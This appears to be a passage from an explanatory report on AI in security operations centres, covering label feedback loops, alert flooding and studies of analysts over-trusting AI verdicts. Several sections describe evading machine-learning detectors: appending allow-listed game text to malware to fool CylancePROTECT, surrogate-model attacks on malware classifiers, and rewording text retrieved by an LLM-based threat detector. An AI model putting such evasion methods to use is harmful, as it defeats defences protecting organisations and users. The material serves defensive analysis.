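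A SOC creates a similar loop when it retrains a classifier on its analysts' decisions. Suppose an attacker logs in to the accountant's account through a commercial VPN, and an analyst mistakenly closes the alert as benign. The next retraining includes the alert's features, such as the VPN address and the country, labelled "benign". The classifier then rates similar alerts as less suspicious, and the filter may suppress them. Analysts don't investigate suppressed alerts, so they don't produce the labels that would correct the mistake.

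In an invented example, a SOC gets 1,000 alerts of this type each month, and 20 of them are attacks. In the first month, analysts recognise 8 attacks and close the other 12. The filter suppresses any type with less than a 1% chance of being an attack, and the SOC stores suppressed alerts as benign examples.

| Month | Real attacks | Attacks in the new labels | Share of attacks in all labels so far |
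|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0.27% |

The true share stays at 2%, but after the first month a classifier that learns the labels perfectly estimates it at 0.8%, so the filter suppresses the whole type. The classifier then seems to improve, because from the second month on every new label matches its benign verdicts.

It is unclear how often such loops form in working SOCs, but some wrong labels are inevitable. The twelve SOC employees whom Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese tested misjudged 17% of the alarms from their own workplace. An attacker could also exploit the loop without any analyst making a mistake. If harmless activity repeatedly sets off the same alert, analysts will correctly label it benign, and a later attack that looks the same will get a lower score.

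To break the loop, the SOC can leave automatically closed alerts out of the training data and correct old labels when it discovers a breach. It can also thoroughly investigate a random sample of alerts from each suppressed type. In this example, attacks make up 2% of the type, so 100 checks have an 87% chance of including at least one attack. Sampling works much better here than across all cleared alerts, where attacks are far rarer.

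### Slipping past a trained classifier

An attacker can also alter a malicious file until the classifier misjudges it, without changing the training data. In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported a way to do this against CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to label programs as malicious or benign.

The researchers switched on detailed logging in their copy of the product, which showed how different features affected a file's score. According to MITRE ATLAS, they found a second model that could overrule the main one in a file's favour. SC Media traces the weakness to an allow-list that covered parts of a video game, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers copied text from the game onto the end of malicious files. This did not change what the malware did, but the product now rated most of the files as harmless.

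Estimates of the success rate differ. In a summary in the AI Incident Database, the researchers report success with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even a 50% rate would be useful to an attacker, because anyone with a copy of the product can test different files in private.

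Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and had released a patch by 21 July. It added controls against tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features, and advised vendors to keep using fixed rules and other traditional methods alongside machine learning.

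Later work supported that warning. In a 2021 exercise recorded in the ATLAS catalogue, researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of their own malware classifiers, knowing which features it used but not how it weighted them. They trained a stand-in model on the classifier's verdicts and altered malware until it got past the stand-in. Most of the altered files also got past the real classifier.

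The same approach works on text. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) used a stand-in classifier to find small wording changes to the attack descriptions that a language model retrieves. In the easiest case, a description of port scanning, changing five words was enough.

Altered inputs can also make a confidence score misleading. In another exercise in the catalogue, a detector was more than 99% confident that some network traffic came from malware. After researchers removed a few rarely used fields from the traffic, the detector labelled it benign with more than 80% confidence. Calibrating the detector on ordinary traffic does not prevent this, because the attacker chooses inputs that the detector gets wrong. A tool that watches behaviour, as SentinelOne's did with 3CX's app, could still detect malware disguised by adding text to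 its file, because the added text does not change how the program behaves.

### Burying the real alert

An attacker who cannot prevent an alert may still be able to hide it among many others. In the queue described earlier, 300 alerts arrive and the shift gets through 120. Suppose the attacker sets off 600 more with simple scans and failed logins. If the real alert is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, the chance that someone opens it falls from 40% to 13%. If the software ranks at least 120 of the new alerts above it, nobody opens it during that shift. The extra alerts may also lead tired analysts to write a blanket suppression rule that hides alerts about later attacks.

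An AI investigator can read far more alerts than a person. AIDA cost 11 cents per alert in its benchmark, so examining 600 extra alerts at that rate would cost $66. But a flood of failed attacks is still malicious, so the AI could correctly escalate many of these alerts and move the overload to the next analyst.

Grouping similar alerts helps more. If the SOC treats 600 alerts from one address as a single case, the queue grows from 300 items to 301. An attacker who uses many addresses can defeat simple grouping, and a group that is too broad could hide the real alert. The SOC can limit these risks by keeping alerts about important accounts out of large groups and reserving part of each shift to review those alerts.

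A flood also gives defenders a clue, as the burst of uploads did in the VirusTotal case. The flood is easiest to see where traffic is usually light. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, at least 27% of all alerts already came from failed attempts, so a moderate flood might have looked like an ordinary day. Analysts who notice a surge should look for different kinds of alerts from the same hours, since a flood would be meant to hide them.

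## Do analysts follow wrong advice?

Analysts often accept a wrong all-clear. In a trial with professionals, analysts missed the attack 46% of the time when AI wrongly labelled a malicious email as safe, compared with 17% for those who worked without AI. False alarms had no clear effect. In some experiments, students were reluctant to accept advice from AI, but the two results are compatible.

### A trial with 167 analysts

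Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or opening malware. Most of the reported emails are harmless, but someone has to check them. Microsoft has an agent that gives each reported email a verdict and a short explanation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested it on 167 outside security analysts, randomly assigned to three groups.

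| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Its verdicts, explanations and usual accuracy |

Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, using screenshots, lists of links and attachments that the researchers had made safe. The emails came from a set of 93, and experts had found 11 of those to be malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors. To make a false assurance, he changed the verdict on a malicious email and attached the agent's explanation for a similar harmless one. For example, he paired a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made false alarms in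 a similar way.

In every set of 25 emails, the agent gave one false assurance and one false alarm. It was right about 4 of the 5 emails it called malicious and 19 of the 20 it called harmless. Bono told the Aware group to expect about this accuracy, 80% for emails called malicious and 95% for those called harmless.

Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Their pay depended on how they ranked on speed and accuracy combined, from $85 for the top tenth to $35 for those outside the top 30% who made an honest effort. Extra checking took time, as it does on a real shift, so it could reduce their pay.

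### The gains

According to Bono, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure is an estimate for a setup that nobody in the trial used, in which analysts see only the emails the agent calls malicious and the software closes the rest. Bono calculated it from the Aware group's answers on emails the agent called malicious, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails are malicious. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the shorter queue and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

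Bono also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The score was 0.53 for the control group, 0.93 with a perfect agent and 0.77 with the less accurate one. Recall was 70% with the less accurate agent and 79% for the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience.

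The units in the trial's timing table are inconsistent. For the Aware group, the table lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 per harmless one, but 50.5 seconds per email overall. The numbers make sense if they are in minutes and the overall figure is the total for all 25 emails, since 5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50. The control group's figures fit the same reading. The Aware group would then have spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for the control group.

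Bono takes this extra time as a sign that analysts were not just approving the agent's malicious verdicts. But the Aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people were still getting used to the task, which may also have slowed them down. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so we could have used its times to judge how much the order mattered, but they are not in the table.

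### The effect of the planted errors

The next table shows how often analysts called an email malicious. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email unaided.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Benign (false assurance) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Benign | 14% | 35% |
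| Harmless | Malicious (false alarm) | 54% | 48% |

The agent's "benign" verdicts made analysts much less likely to raise a false alarm about a harmless email, but also much less likely to catch a malicious one. Its "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference.

Each analyst saw only one false assurance, so the 46% who missed the attack were about 26 of 56 people, and the 17% who missed it in the control group were about 9 of 52. The difference of 29 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so some harm is very likely, but its size is uncertain. For false alarms, the difference was 6 points with a margin of about 19, so the trial can't rule out that they also mislead analysts, perhaps quite often.

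The order of the emails may also explain part of the effect. In the Aware group, the false assurance came somewhere among 19 harmless emails, and a long run of them could make anyone less alert. Here too, Bono does not report the Blind group's results.

Real errors may affect analysts differently from planted ones. An agent is more likely to be wrong about a confusing email, which analysts might also misjudge without its advice. If so, the wrong advice would do less additional harm. The agent's explanation might also contain a contradiction that reveals the error, whereas Bono made sure that the planted explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails. However, an attacker could write an email specifically to fool both the agent and the analyst.

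### Worse judgement or a higher bar?

The agent's benign verdicts could have made analysts worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. Alternatively, analysts may have still been able to tell them apart as well as before, but wanted stronger evidence before calling an email malicious. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that each email looks suspicious to the analyst to some degree. Malicious emails look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some harmless ones. The analyst sets a threshold and calls an email malicious if it looks more suspicious than that. In the simplest version, the levels of suspicion for each kind of email follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width.

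Let H be the share of malicious emails that the analyst catches and F the share of harmless emails that the analyst wrongly calls malicious. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the analyst can tell malicious emails from harmless ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion measures how much evidence the analyst needs before calling an email malicious. It is zero when that threshold is halfway between the two curves, positive if the analyst is reluctant to do so, and negative if the analyst does so readily.

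For the emails that the agent called benign, the Aware group had H = 54% and F = 14%. Since z(54%) is 0.10 and z(14%) is −1.08, d′ is 0.10 + 1.08 = 1.18 and c is −½ × (0.10 − 1.08) = 0.49.

| Group | Malicious emails caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Control | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |

The advice mainly raised people's threshold for calling an email malicious. If the control group had kept its sensitivity of 1.34 but raised its threshold to 0.49, it would have caught 57% of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged 12% of the legitimate ones, almost the same rates as the Aware group. The small difference in sensitivity between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

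This calculation uses each group's pooled rates, and Bono does not report the result. Pooling hides differences between analysts, so the same averages could arise if some changed their threshold a lot and others not at all.

If the analysts had copied the agent about a third of the time and otherwise judged like the control group, they would have caught 54% of the malicious emails, as they actually did, but raised false alarms on about 23% of the harmless ones. They actually raised false alarms on 14%. This suggests that most analysts still looked at the emails, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

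### Was it a mistake to trust the agent?

An analyst who knows that a benign verdict is right 95% of the time has good reason to want stronger evidence before overruling it. The trial's scoring also rewarded trust. On the 20 emails that the agent called benign, the average scores out of 23 work out as follows:

- The control group earned 19 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.83 = 15.7 points.
- The Aware group earned 19 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.54 = 18.5 points.
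- An analyst who accepted every benign verdict without opening the email would have earned 19 points, and finished much sooner.

By this measure, the Aware group checked too much. But the result depends on the scoring, which counted a missed attack as only four times as bad as a false alarm. Per 20 emails, the advice prevented about four false alarms and added 0.29 missed attacks, so it did more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes half an hour to deal with, that threshold is equivalent to about seven hours' work, and a stolen password can easily do more harm than that.

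The 46% figure doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because how much checking is enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. The practical problem for a SOC is that analysts may check only as much as their workload and targets encourage, even when a miss would be very harmful. Bono instead concludes that analysts add so little to benign verdicts that the software might as well not show them these emails.

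### When people distrust AI

Students in a Dutch experiment were more likely to reject advice if they thought it came from AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students in computer science eight reports each from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report described a software flaw and what was known about attacks on it. The students had about three hours of training beforehand and up to two hours for the task.

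A recommendation at the end of each report rated the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw as medium or high. The researchers attributed it either to an invented senior analyst, "A. Milliband", with over 15 years' experience, or to an invented machine-learning algorithm, "HackHunter", with high accuracy scores. In half the cases, they changed the recommendation so that it contradicted the centre's own rating.

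The odds that a student disagreed with a recommendation were 1.9 times as high when it came from the algorithm. The odds were only 1.4 times as high when the recommendation was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The supposed source seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the advice was right. Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing that other students had, but the researchers found no sign that they were better at rejecting wrong advice.

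Two features of the design weaken these results. All eight flaws had at some point moved from medium to high in the centre's own ratings, so many of the "wrong" recommendations may have been hard to recognise. In the schedule for the first of two student groups, every recommendation from the human was "medium" and every one from the algorithm was "high". Those students may have disliked the algorithm or simply thought that a "high" rating was too severe.

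A pilot study in the Netherlands had a similar result. It gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to approve a software update. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* reports that participants trusted the same advice less when it was attributed to AI than when it was attributed to a cybersecurity adviser.

These findings are compatible with the Microsoft trial's, because the trial compared AI advice with no advice, while the Dutch experiment compared AI advice with a human expert's. Suppose an analyst catches 83% of malicious emails without advice, 54% after an AI calls them benign, and 40% after a senior colleague does (the last figure is invented). This analyst trusts the AI less than the colleague, but still misses many more malicious emails with the AI's wrong advice than with none.

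The settings may also have affected how much people relied on the advice. The analysts in the trial knew how often the agent was right and earned more for working quickly. The Dutch students were given only a vague claim about accuracy, had no bonus for speed, and had an average of up to 15 minutes per report. A SOC is more like the trial in these respects, so over-reliance is probably the greater danger there. But the trial lasted about an hour, and analysts who have seen a tool make mistakes over several months may well be more sceptical.

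### Are some people harder to mislead?

Training might help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

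The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are out of all trials in the analysis, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for factors such as age and knowledge of AI.

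The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of trials, but these figures are probably far too high. The paper reports including only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Yet the totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what we would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice. If all those rounds were included, people whose first answer already matched the correct advice were also counted as rejecting it.

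The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not fully explain it. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public had also taken part three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

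The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. If the same holds in a SOC, a short introduction to AI could make analysts more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

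Personality might also matter, but the evidence is limited. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to two groups of master's students. One group of 11 worked without AI, and the other group of 10 could use any language model. The students with a language model generally did better. For example, 88% of them recognised a legitimate email as harmless, compared with 18% of the others.

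The researchers also measured resilience, the ability to recover from stress, with a six-question scale. They concluded that more resilient students used the language models better and that less resilient ones were more prone to automation bias. But the ten students with a language model had nearly the same scores, averaging 17.9 on a scale from 6 to 30 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the "high" and "low" scorers probably differed by only a point or two. That difference is too small to justify choosing or training analysts by resilience.

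The study's main example of a model misleading students is also doubtful. In one task, students matched four defences to four threats. Pekaric and colleagues write that students with a language model often misapplied redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies) to skilled intruders and unknown software flaws. But their chart shows that all of these students matched it to ransomware, which they describe as a suitable choice.

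The same chart does show that the models made students' answers more alike. Everyone with a language model gave the same answer for two of the four defences, while the other students spread their answers across all four threats. In a SOC, this could make a second analyst's review of a decision less reliable, because two analysts who consult the same assistant may agree as a result of receiving the same wrong advice.

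### What practitioners worry about

In interviews, Thurner and colleagues (2026) asked 25 practitioners to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious, ahead of invented or inaccurate output, bias, declining performance over time, and data leaks. The researchers' list left out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, which many participants raised themselves, so the ranking doesn't show that they considered over-reliance worse than an attack.

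Most participants blamed over-reliance on people and working conditions more than on the technology. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. The researchers grouped their explanations into seven human factors:

| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior staff do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use makes people less able to check things independently |
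| Normalisation | As trust grows, people gradually stop questioning the output |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a tempting shortcut when there is too much work |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired analysts have less energy for critical thinking |
| Presentation | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | People who share a decision with an AI feel less responsible for it |

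These are practitioners' own theories, and experiments have so far tested few of them directly. The Microsoft trial rewarded speed in every group, so it can't show whether time pressure made the false assurances more harmful. It also doesn't report whether junior analysts accepted the false assurances more often than senior ones. In the Dutch experiment, students with more security experience agreed with advice more often, but none of them had the experience of a senior analyst.

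Some practitioners said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others considered the models most useful for junior SOC staff. If both groups are right, the analysts who benefit most from a model may be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

One SOC manager described how normalisation might happen. People get used to a model in daily life, then use it at work, where it also does well. At some point they skip the review because that is easier, "and then they skip it again and again." Eventually the model makes more and more of the decisions, though nobody chose this.

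Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people using an AI triage tool in a simulated SOC. Some participants gradually accepted more of its recommendations and spent less time on each decision. Others saw the tool make an early mistake and kept checking and overruling it even after it had improved. Both habits tended to last once they had formed.

It is less clear that the early mistakes caused the lasting distrust. According to the paper, all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, and the tool behaved the same way for each of them. If so, they all saw the same early mistakes, and the difference between them must have come from how they reacted. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants, not all of whom were professional analysts.

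A nearly perfect model could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A better tool can still reduce the total number of missed attacks, because it gives wrong advice less often, and one engineer in the interviews argued that over-reliance would stop mattering if models never made mistakes. But a SOC shouldn't expect its analysts to catch the same share of a tool's mistakes after the tool improves.

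### Loss of skill

Over time, analysts who rely on an assistant might lose the ability to work without one. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed compared this to the decline in map reading, which fewer people can do now that they have satellite navigation. The analyst feared that SOCs would raise a generation of staff who depend completely on language models.

In signal detection theory, a loss of skill would reduce analysts' sensitivity, whereas analysts in the Microsoft trial mostly raised their bar for calling an email malicious. They could in principle lower that bar again as soon as someone warned them that the agent was unreliable. If the control group's sensitivity fell from 1.34 to 0.8 while its bar stayed the same, it would catch 75% of malicious emails instead of 83%, and its false alarms would rise from 35% to 45%. Lowering the bar would catch more attacks but add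 still more false alarms, so the analysts would need practice to recover.

Skill loss could also undermine human review. Junior analysts traditionally learn by triaging many ordinary alerts, the work SOCs most want to automate. If juniors only approve an assistant's verdicts, they may never gain the expertise to recognise its mistakes. The effect would take years to show, because today's senior analysts learned without such tools.

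But analysts can also learn from assistants. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people, 34 of whom looked for phishing and 24 for intrusions. With the help of a language model, participants raised fewer false alarms in the phishing task and missed fewer attacks in the intrusion task. They also showed a learning effect when they went back to working alone. In the interviews, the security chief of a large company said that new employees were learning the job much faster with a language model that writes training material and tests them on it.

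The short-term gain in these results was among beginners, and experienced staff could still slowly lose skill. The effect probably depends on how people use the tool. Analysts may learn something by asking why a login looks suspicious, but they get little practice if they only click "close".

None of these studies followed analysts for long enough to measure a loss of skill. A SOC could measure this by having analysts judge a set of old cases without the assistant every few months. The set would need to include plenty of real attacks. The SOC should calculate sensitivity (how well analysts distinguish attacks from harmless activity) as well as the share of attacks caught, since an analyst can catch more attacks just by calling everything malicious.

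## Do explanations and confidence scores help analysts catch errors?

An explanation helps an analyst catch an error only when checking it takes much less work than investigating the alert from scratch. Explanations are meant to help analysts notice bad reasons and reject the verdict, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In the Microsoft trial, nearly half of the analysts accepted the false assurances, which came with plausible explanations.

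### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

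In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Tracing a line through a maze that size is quicker than solving it. In medium mazes, the path did not help when the researchers wrote it out in words ("left, up, right"), because following the words took about as much effort as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. So how much people check seems to depend partly on the effort it takes and the reward they get for it, and a SOC can change both.

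*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from 29 earlier results on tasks that included fraud detection and medical treatment. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations let people verify the answer, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the maze experiments.

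They also point out that one answer can be easier to verify than its opposite. A path that reaches the exit proves that a maze has a solution, but one dead end doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, one record of stolen files can show that an attack is real, but a single record usually can't show that a login was harmless. Explanations should therefore help analysts more with alarms than with assurances that an event is harmless, although wrong assurances seem to mislead them more. Harmless events are easier to verify when they have a definite cause that someone can look up, such as a security test that the SOC ordered.

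### One alert explained in two ways

Suppose the accountant's São Paulo login was an attack, the attacker has started forwarding the account's mail, and the tool wrongly says "likely benign". It could explain the verdict in either of these ways:

| | Explanation | How the analyst can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | The login fits the user's normal behaviour. The main factors were the address's reputation (41%), travel history (33%) and time of day (26%). | Repeat most of the investigation |
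| Easy to check | The account used this VPN provider on 12 of the past 30 days. Nobody changed its mail settings in the hour after the login. | Open the two linked searches |

The percentages in the first explanation describe how the classifier weighed its inputs. They may be accurate, but the analyst could not check them against the logs. The second explanation makes a false claim about the mail settings, but the linked search would show the analyst the forwarding in seconds.

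An analyst who handles 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, which is enough time to open two links. If repeating the investigation takes 20 minutes, an analyst who did so for every alert would get through only 24 per shift.

An explanation can mislead by omission even when the analyst can check it. If the second explanation mentioned only the VPN, the analyst would find the claim true and become more confident in the wrong verdict. The tool should therefore also list the usual searches that it did not run or could not complete.

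### Definite wording

Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied 58 people, none of them professional security analysts. Participants judged some cases alone and others with a language model they could question. Those in the phishing task judged three emails each way, and those in the intrusion task judged two samples of network traffic each way.

| Task | Measure | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
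|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| Phishing | Recall | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 73% | 78% | 100% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 59% | 75% | 50% |

In both tasks, people working with the model had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than either people or the model alone. Participants replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one 28 times, and a right answer with the model's wrong one 8 times. They also kept a wrong answer despite the model's correct advice 14 times.

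In the phishing task, the odds that participants followed the model were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite answer, such as "This is a phishing email", as when it hedged. Definite wording helped when the answer was right and led to more errors when it was wrong. One participant wrote, "I think AI convinced me to change my mind (easily)". But explanations sometimes gave people a reason to doubt the verdict. One participant in the intrusion task decided not to follow the model's advice after noticing that it had called some traffic normal while pointing out suspicious values in it.

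The improvement with the model is uncertain because the tasks were small. With six emails, one unusually easy or hard message could change the results substantially. Everyone in the intrusion task also worked alone first and with the model second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Tariq and colleagues did not assign the definite wording at random, and the model may have used it more often in cases that people also found clearer. The models, Llama 2 7B for phishing and GPT-4 for intrusions, are old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on such cases, but that doesn't make people better at rejecting a wrong answer stated confidently.

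### Warnings and confidence scores

Telling people how often the AI is wrong can help them make fewer errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments on a classification task. Stating the AI's error rate reduced participants' errors in one experiment, and a general warning that the AI could be wrong reduced them in another. In the third, people who had read a general warning still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them, though they copied its mistakes less when they decided alone.

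Many analysts in the Microsoft trial accepted a false assurance even though they knew the agent's error rate. An error rate doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

A confidence score should give analysts at least a rough guide to which recommendations might be wrong, but the way a tool displays the score matters. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and added a red flag if the score was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the scores from the start said "yes" to 20% of findings scored 55% to 59% and to 48% of findings scored 60% to 65%.

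The AI was hardly more confident about the flagged findings, so most of that jump probably came from the flag, even though the radiologists could see the exact score next to it. A security tool that labels everything above a cut-off "malicious" could have the same effect on analysts. Marking scores near the cut-off as uncertain would be safer, even if the scores are well calibrated.

### Four ways to explain an alert

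The most direct comparison of explanation styles for security alerts comes from Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triage simulated alerts with four styles of explanation:

- Confidence bars showed how likely the tool's recommendation was to be right.
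- Written reasons gave two or three sentences, from an observation to a conclusion.
- Counterfactuals described what would change the result, for example that the alert would rank lower if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying out other values.
- The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let the user open a written reason below it.

| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) |
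|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Participants did significantly better with counterfactuals or the hybrid than with confidence bars or written reasons, but the difference between 78% and 82% was not significant. Each participant saw only four alerts in each style, so that difference is about four of the 96 decisions made per style. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but does not report rotating the alerts between them. If the same four alerts always came with the same style, one hard alert could lower that style's score by up to 25 percentage points.

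The study also does not show whether any style helps people catch errors, because Rajhans does not separate the results for right and wrong recommendations or say how often the AI was right. If the AI was right 85% of the time, a participant who agreed with everything would have scored 85%, better than the average for any of the four styles. The hybrid's higher scores could then mean only that it made people agree with the AI more often. The study also had no comparison group working without AI.

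Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a general questionnaire about trust in automation, so someone who completely trusted a useless tool would get the highest score.

Some of the observations fit the other evidence better. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them without question. Counterfactuals took more effort, but they can direct an analyst to the fact a verdict depends on. If that fact is an entry in a threat list, the analyst can look up who added it and why.

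### Evidence without a recommendation

A tool can also lay out the evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. Tim Miller proposed this approach, hypothesis-driven decision support, in 2023. For the accountant's alert, the display might look like this:

| | The accountant switched on a VPN | Someone stole the password |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | The account has used this VPN provider before | Mail forwarding to an outside address began after the login |
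| Evidence against | The accountant has never forwarded mail before | No failed logins came before this one |
| Still unknown | Whether the accountant set up the forwarding | Which device made the login |

The analyst has to compare the two explanations and can see the gaps in the evidence. A tool that only gave reasons for "likely benign" would probably leave out the right-hand column.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this design with 290 members of the public. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One of the five groups had no AI, and a second could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The other three received recommendations that were right 70% of the time: one group saw them alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring alternatives.

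Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. In signal detection terms, their criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. A fall of 0.34 is fairly large, and among the unaided analysts in the Microsoft trial it would raise the share of attacks caught from 83% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 35% to 48%. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as the group without AI.

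Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, because a test that measured only accuracy would miss it. But the participants without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was there, so a lower criterion isn't necessarily worse. It could be useful in a SOC, where a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. The danger is that the tool changes an analyst's standard without anyone deciding that it should. The shift can also go the other way, as in the Microsoft trial, where benign verdicts raised the criterion.

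Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their "experts" were participants who knew more about such puzzles, not professionals. They were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict how much evidence they required. This doesn't quite prove that recommendations shifted both groups equally, but it gives a SOC little reason to assume that senior analysts are immune.

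People without a recommendation took about two thirds longer per puzzle than those who received only a recommendation (48.5 seconds compared with 28.9). An analyst with a full queue may not have that much extra time for every alert. The display, like a summary, can also omit the mail forwarding.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors have long used them, for example checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

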